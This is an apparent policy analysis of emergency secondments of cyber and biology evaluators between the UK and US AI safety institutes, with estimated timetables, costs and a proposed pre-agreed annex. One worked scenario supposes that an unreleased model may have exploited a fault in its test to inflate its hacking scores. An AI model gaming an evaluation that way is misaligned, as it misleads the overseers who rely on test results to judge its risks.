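The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency agreed in 2009 that each would post a liaison official in the other's offices. They had arranged in 2003 to share confidential information. An FDA regulation allows the agency to give companies' commercial information to a foreign regulator that promises in writing to protect it.

Trade secrets took longer to resolve. The FDA generally needed the owner's consent to share them until 2012, when Congress relaxed the rule only for information about inspections. The two sides were close partners and already had officials in each other's buildings, but they did not complete the agreement they needed to exchange full inspection reports until 2017, five years after the law changed.

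A liaison official who is already in place needs no visa, pass or introduction when a problem arises. However, liaison officials do not do the host's own work.

### How far do these comparisons go?

Wildfire lending shows how quickly two governments can move people when almost nothing is secret. A visiting crew leader needs a map, a radio and a briefing, which the host is happy to provide. None of the times in the deployments table include a foreign disclosure decision or a company's consent, so ten days is closer to a best case than a typical time for work that needs either.

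Fire agencies also have recognised jobs, so an American official who asks for a division supervisor has a good idea of what that person can do. AI testers have no comparable grades, so the home institute would have to describe each person's skills and the host would have to take more on trust. Australia and the United States also have more than 20 years' experience of exchanging fire crews, but they still had trouble over working hours in 2026.

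The defence programme is misleading in the opposite direction, because its year of preparation includes finding a project, choosing a candidate and matching that person with a laboratory. An institute that already knew whom it wanted and why could skip most of these steps. The programme therefore does not show that security approval itself takes a year, or how much faster officials could give it under pressure.

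The medicines posts need the least adjustment as a comparison, because liaison officials do similar work in most fields, but they offer no evidence about sending a second person at short notice. An urgent loan of a security-cleared specialist between cyber agencies such as GCHQ and the National Security Agency would be a closer comparison than any of the four examples. Such loans may well be routine, but intelligence agencies have little reason to publish how long they take.

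## How quickly could an expert be lent in an emergency?

A British cyber evaluator with the right clearance could probably start useful work at the US institute 6 to 35 days after a request (est.). That assumes officials work on most of the steps at once and NIST waives the 30 days' notice it usually requires for a foreign guest. Without the waiver, it would take at least 33 days (est.), which is too slow to count as short notice. An American biologist could start work in London after 7 to 40 days (est.). Neither government appears to publish times for most of the steps, so "est." marks every duration that rests on judgement, including totals.

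### Two worked cases

Suppose American testers find that an unreleased model breaks into well-defended networks far more often than its predecessor. They can't tell whether the result is real or the model exploited a fault in the test, so the US institute asks the UK institute for a cyber evaluator who has seen both cases before. The evaluator is a British citizen with Developed Vetting, the top secret clearance.

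In the second case, British testers get a model to write what look like workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Only someone with the right laboratory experience can judge whether the instructions would work. The UK institute asks for an American biologist who already has a top secret clearance.

The table gives calendar days for each step.

| Step | UK cyber evaluator to the US | US biologist to London |
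|---|---|---|
| Approval by both governments | 1–7 (est.) | 2–10 (est.) |
| Legal authority and written terms | 2–10 (est.) | 3–21 (est.) |
| Visa | 3–21 (est.) | 3–23 (est.) |
| Host's checks on a guest | 3–10 with a waiver (est.) | 1–5 (est.) |
| Clearance certification | 2–10 (est.) | 2–10 (est.) |
| Disclosure decision | 2–14 (est.) | 2–14 (est.) |
| Developer's consent | 1–17 (est.) | 1–7 (est.) |
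| Travel, computer access and briefing | 2–7 (est.) | 2–7 (est.) |
| **Total in sequence** | **16–96 (est.)** | **16–97 (est.)** |
| **Total in parallel** | **6–35 (est.)** | **7–40 (est.)** |

A few of these figures have some basis in the record. The British visa range allows two days (est.) to sponsor the biologist and submit the application, then between one day and the Home Office's usual three weeks for a decision. The 17 days for a developer's consent comes from Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of how long the White House's September request kept new American models from the UK institute. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted almost three weeks. Both disputes were about access to models in general, so a dispute over one visitor might be shorter, but nobody has tested this.

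If each step waits for the one before, the slow cases take more than three months (est.). If the six steps between approval and travel instead start together, the total is the approval time, plus the slowest of the six, plus the time for travel and setup. For the evaluator's slow case, that is 7 + 21 + 7 = 35 days (est.).

The parallel totals are optimistic because every middle step has to go well. Suppose each of the six steps has an independent 80% chance of finishing within a week. The chance that all six do is 0.8 to the power of six, or about 26%. Raising each chance to 90% would double that to about 53%. So an official who wants a reliable loan should look for the step most likely to go wrong, even if it is usually quick.

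#### The evaluator's timetable

The 30-day notice has the largest effect in the first case. If NIST insisted on it, the parallel total would be 33 to 44 days (est.) and the sequential total 43 to 116 days (est.). The figures in the table assume an A visa, which is for foreign officials. A J-1 exchange visa fits a secondment better, but the evaluator could not apply for one until NIST had reviewed the stay and prepared the paperwork. That wait would raise the parallel total to 9 to 45 days (est.).

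The evaluator could start looking for faults in the test before anyone decides which intelligence reports Britain may see, provided the developer consents and the test records are on an unclassified system.

#### The biologist's timetable

The second case has no fixed notice period, but its legal authority is less certain. Under the 1948 law that seems to fit best, the State Department must agree to the loan. If its lawyers took three weeks, paying for a faster British visa would cut the slow total only from 40 days to 38 (est.).

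The US institute may not have a biologist to spare. In 2024 it got help with biology from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, and the 1948 law could cover an employee of either. Including their employees would widen the choice of experts but require another agency's approval.

#### How this compares with an emergency's own timetable

A lent expert would arrive after the first decisions had been made. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a 24-hour limit for notifying a government agency, which would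 then coordinate containment. Even in the estimated six-day case, the expert would arrive after all three deadlines. A secondee could help explain what went wrong and check whether a repair worked, but the host's own staff would have to contain the damage.

### An evaluator with no clearance

Now suppose the best cyber evaluator in London is a French citizen who moved there in early 2025 and has no clearance. They could do only unclassified work in the United States, so certification and disclosure would not be needed. The sequential total falls to 12–72 days (est.). The parallel total stays at 6–35 days (est.) because neither step was the slowest. This assumes the visa and NIST's checks take no longer than they would for a British citizen, which may be too optimistic.

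Not having a clearance mainly limits what an evaluator can do after arriving, because a cleared colleague would have to handle any work involving intelligence.

Waiting for a clearance would not help. A Security Check, which gives access to secret material, takes about six weeks on average. Adding one day for approval, two for certification and two for travel and setup brings the total to an estimated 47 days, and the evaluator would still not have access to top secret material. The French evaluator has also lived in Britain for less than two years, well short of the five that vetting officials usually expect. If the work is secret, London should send someone who already has a clearance, even if they are a slightly weaker evaluator.

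### How do the alternatives compare?

The institutes could also work together remotely, send someone on a short visit, or keep a liaison officer in the other country. A roster of people cleared in advance could speed up a secondment.

| Option | Time to useful work | Access | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote joint work | Hours to 2 days (est.) | Whatever the host can lawfully send or show on a call | Part of an expert's week |
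| Short visit | 3–14 days (est.) | Meetings and escorted work, for up to 14 days a year at NIST | Up to two weeks' work and about £4,300 in travel and living costs |
| Standing liaison officer | Same day, once in post (est.) | What the host chooses to tell the home government | One person all year, about £230,000 |
| Secondment from a prepared roster | 6–12 days (est.) | As for a full secondment | Preparation every year, then the same cost as a secondment |
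| Secondment from scratch | 6–35 days with a waiver, 33–44 without (est.) | The host's team, systems and records, within its rules | One person for three months, about £68,600 including the host's time |

The cost figures are for a British expert in the United States and use the same assumed salary, housing and travel costs as the earlier example of a three-month loan. Arranging the visit could take up to two weeks because a British official may need a visa.

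Remote work is the obvious choice for the first day. The institutes can compare results on models that both already have, and either can run the other's software. Dangerous biological instructions are harder to share, because few people should have copies. The American biologist might be able to read them at the British embassy in Washington, if the embassy has a suitable room and a secure link to London. The biologist would then need no British visa and might answer the main question in an afternoon.

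A liaison officer can start faster than any visitor, but keeping one in post is an expensive way to prepare for a rare event. The post is easier to justify if the officer also handles routine cooperation, such as planning joint tests and following up on approvals. One officer is unlikely to be an expert in both hacking and biology, so in an emergency the officer would mostly find the right people and help them through the process.

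The roster would mainly prevent long delays. With agreed terms and papers ready, approval might take one or two days, the visa three to seven, and travel and setup two or three. The slow case would then fall from 35 days to 12 (est.), close to the ten days Australian firefighters took to reach Canada's fires in 2025. The best case would stay at 6 days (est.).

A roster also needs more than one name. If each person has a 50% chance of being free and willing to go, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of three can. This assumes their availability is independent, which it would not be if a British emergency kept all of them busy.

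#### Using visits to cover the notice period

If NIST refused a waiver, two visitors in turn could cover most of the 30-day notice period. The first could work there from day 3 to day 16, and the second from day 17 to day 30. The first could return as a guest on day 31 if NIST had received their guest application by day 1. Neither could log in to NIST's internal systems from London beforehand, because that would use up some of their 14 days.

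This plan requires two of the UK institute's evaluators, and American staff would have to escort each one. A security officer might also see it as a way round the rule. But it could get useful work started in the first week without an exception from the Commerce Department, if both visitors could enter the United States in time.

### What have others proposed?

No one appears to have published a proposal for emergency secondments between the UK and US institutes. The closest proposals concern the wider network of institutes or a shared pool of experts.

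In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written before the network first met in November 2024, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) suggested that "research exchanges" could be one of the first ways to cooperate because they are fairly cheap. They did not specify whether people would move or only their findings. They also warned that any collaboration takes staff time, when the more established institutes had only about 20 to 30 employees each.

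The same autumn, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a small secretariat for the network. The paper, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, suggested permanent posts for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States. Other members would fill one to three more posts in rotation. Officials from both institutes would then work together all year, though on organising meetings and sharing information rather than on testing models. They could still be useful contacts when one institute needed someone quickly.

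*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which is mainly about AI models that anyone can download, contains the proposal closest to the biologist's case. It suggests that international bodies concerned with chemical and biological risks, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, could pool experts, rapid-response funding, tools and data from their member countries. This would give London more biologists to choose from. But many of them would come from countries that Britain does not share secrets with, and a company might refuse to show them an unreleased model.

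Governments have mostly discussed exchanges as part of routine cooperation. The UK government said staff exchanges with Australia would strengthen "day to day collaboration". The Cabinet Office said exchanges under the renewed partnership with Canada were meant to build links and share knowledge. Neither announcement mentions lending staff at short notice. Routine exchanges could still help in an emergency, because someone who has already worked in the other institute knows its people and systems.

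### What should a pre-agreed annex contain?

The two governments could add an annex to the 2024 memorandum that settles as much as possible before an emergency. It would need:

- a contact at each institute who can take a request at any hour, and a named official on each side who can approve it
- a one-page request form covering the problem, the skills, the highest classification of the work, the place and the dates
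- the law each side will rely on, with written legal opinions and model letters on pay, liability and ownership of code
- a standing waiver of NIST's 30-day notice for people on the roster, and an agreed visa route in each direction
- a roster of at least three people in each speciality, with their nationality, clearance and recent employers, which both institutes update twice a year
- a draft disclosure letter for each type of job
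- a promise by each institute to seek a clause on secondees in its agreements with AI companies
- a computer and restricted account that the host can activate when the expert arrives
- rules on what the expert may report home, during and after the loan
- each side's right to refuse a request or recall its expert, with a short handover where possible.

The round-the-clock contacts could follow the model in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, which suggests emergency phone lines between AI companies and a government agency. Each institute could share a line with its own national incident team, since neither institute is likely to need a borrowed expert often enough to justify staffing a line alone.

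For the reporting rules, the institutes could adapt the scheme in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025). The paper argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the international network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. A secondee's daily report could use the same categories, so that a careful secondee would not have to ask about everything. For example, the expert might freely report a bug in shared software, never send home an unreleased model's internal details, and ask before describing how the model behaved.

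The standing waiver would save the most time, but the Commerce Department's security director, not the institutes, would have to grant it. The order may also allow waivers only for particular cases, so someone should check that first. If a standing waiver is impossible, the annex should include a completed application that NIST's director can sign on the day of the request.

The annex also needs more than a signature from each institute, because the White House intervened in British testing in September 2026. It should therefore name the White House office that has to approve a loan and a Cabinet Office official with the same role in London. The annex would presumably still be non-binding, so a president or prime minister could ignore it. It would mainly stop lower-level problems from taking up the time officials need for the political decision.

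The institutes should also rehearse the process once a year. They could choose a person from the roster, set a fictional emergency, and carry out every step up to the flight. This would replace many of the estimates here with real times. A short exchange to work on a public model would test the remaining steps at little risk, and would finally carry out the kind of exchange the memorandum said the institutes would explore.

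### Would remote work be enough?

The institutes have apparently worked together without secondments, which supports the view that secondments are unnecessary. They ran their 2024 tests separately and published joint findings on Kimi K3 within a week of its release. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* listed the institute's US counterpart among the partners in three years of testing and research.

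The best reply is that both institutes had access to the models used in those tests. The AI Security Institute also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute might then have no copy to test, and the developer might not want to send one to the UK. An expert would have to travel to the computer that holds the model, possibly at the company.

This argument justifies a secondment only when the evidence can't be sent to the expert and the problem is likely to outlast the paperwork. For a fault in a public model, or a question that an expert can answer on a call, remote work is better because it is faster and burdens the lender less. The institutes should therefore start work remotely and begin the secondment process on the same day. They can cancel the secondment if the calls are enough.

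### Would a loan weaken the lender when it most needs its staff?

A cyber emergency could affect both countries. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that a security breach in an AI system used around the world could cause problems far beyond the region where it began. British demand for cyber experts is also growing. Butcher reported in October that the government planned to use frontier AI to protect its own departments from attack and to give businesses more help through the National Cyber Security Centre. Some of the people best able to advise on these plans probably work at the UK institute.

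The lending institute keeps its expert until the flight. In a four-week emergency, a prepared loan might take 12 days (est.) from request to useful work. The evaluator would work in London for the first nine days, apart from time spent on forms, and spend the next three on travel and setup. London would lose 19 days of work and the US institute would gain 16 (est.). The loan would be worthwhile for the two countries together if the evaluator's work were worth about a fifth more per day in the United States.

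Preparation matters because, by the same calculation, the evaluator in the slow version of an unprepared loan would not leave London until day 28 (est.). The four-week emergency would be over by then, so Britain would be giving up an expert the Americans no longer needed.

The reply works well when only one country has an emergency. When both do, the UK should keep its expert and offer remote help, unless the US holds the only useful evidence and lets the evaluator report home. The annex should make refusal easy, because a government that fears it cannot refuse will put only its least useful people on the roster.

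### Could the guest carry secrets home, or be shut out?

A visiting evaluator would learn sensitive information just by doing the job, and would still remember it after leaving. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might want to keep some of this information to themselves, such as the design of a model under test and techniques for getting it to show its full abilities. Companies might also be less willing to volunteer their models for government testing if they knew that the results would be shared more widely.

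This objection is easier to answer for government secrets. The same proposal suggests that institutes should perhaps share methods for testing national security risks only with partners that already exchange intelligence, as Britain and the United States do. Accepting a British evaluator with a certified clearance would therefore be a smaller step than a similar loan between most other pairs of countries.

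The reply is less convincing for company secrets, because an intelligence agreement does not protect a developer if an evaluator later changes jobs and the developer's techniques reach a competitor. A signed confidentiality agreement and a ban of a few months on working for the developer's rivals would reduce that risk, but the ban might put off good evaluators.

Restrictions that protect secrets also make a visiting evaluator less useful. American officials might discuss the model's behaviour with the evaluator present, then decide what it means in a meeting closed to foreigners. The evaluator would not know whether a suspected fault had influenced the decision or whether someone had misunderstood the finding.

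The host could reduce this problem by giving the evaluator a complete technical task, such as checking whether the test is sound. An American colleague would take the written answer into the closed meeting and bring back any questions that can be shared with Britain. This should work for most faults in software or test design. It would fail if the answer depended on intelligence that the evaluator could not read, because the colleague would be relaying messages between people who each had only part of the evidence. Before agreeing to a loan, the UK institute should ask the Americans which meetings and records will be closed. If those include most of what the evaluator needs, the Americans should use someone from their own government and call the UK institute for advice.
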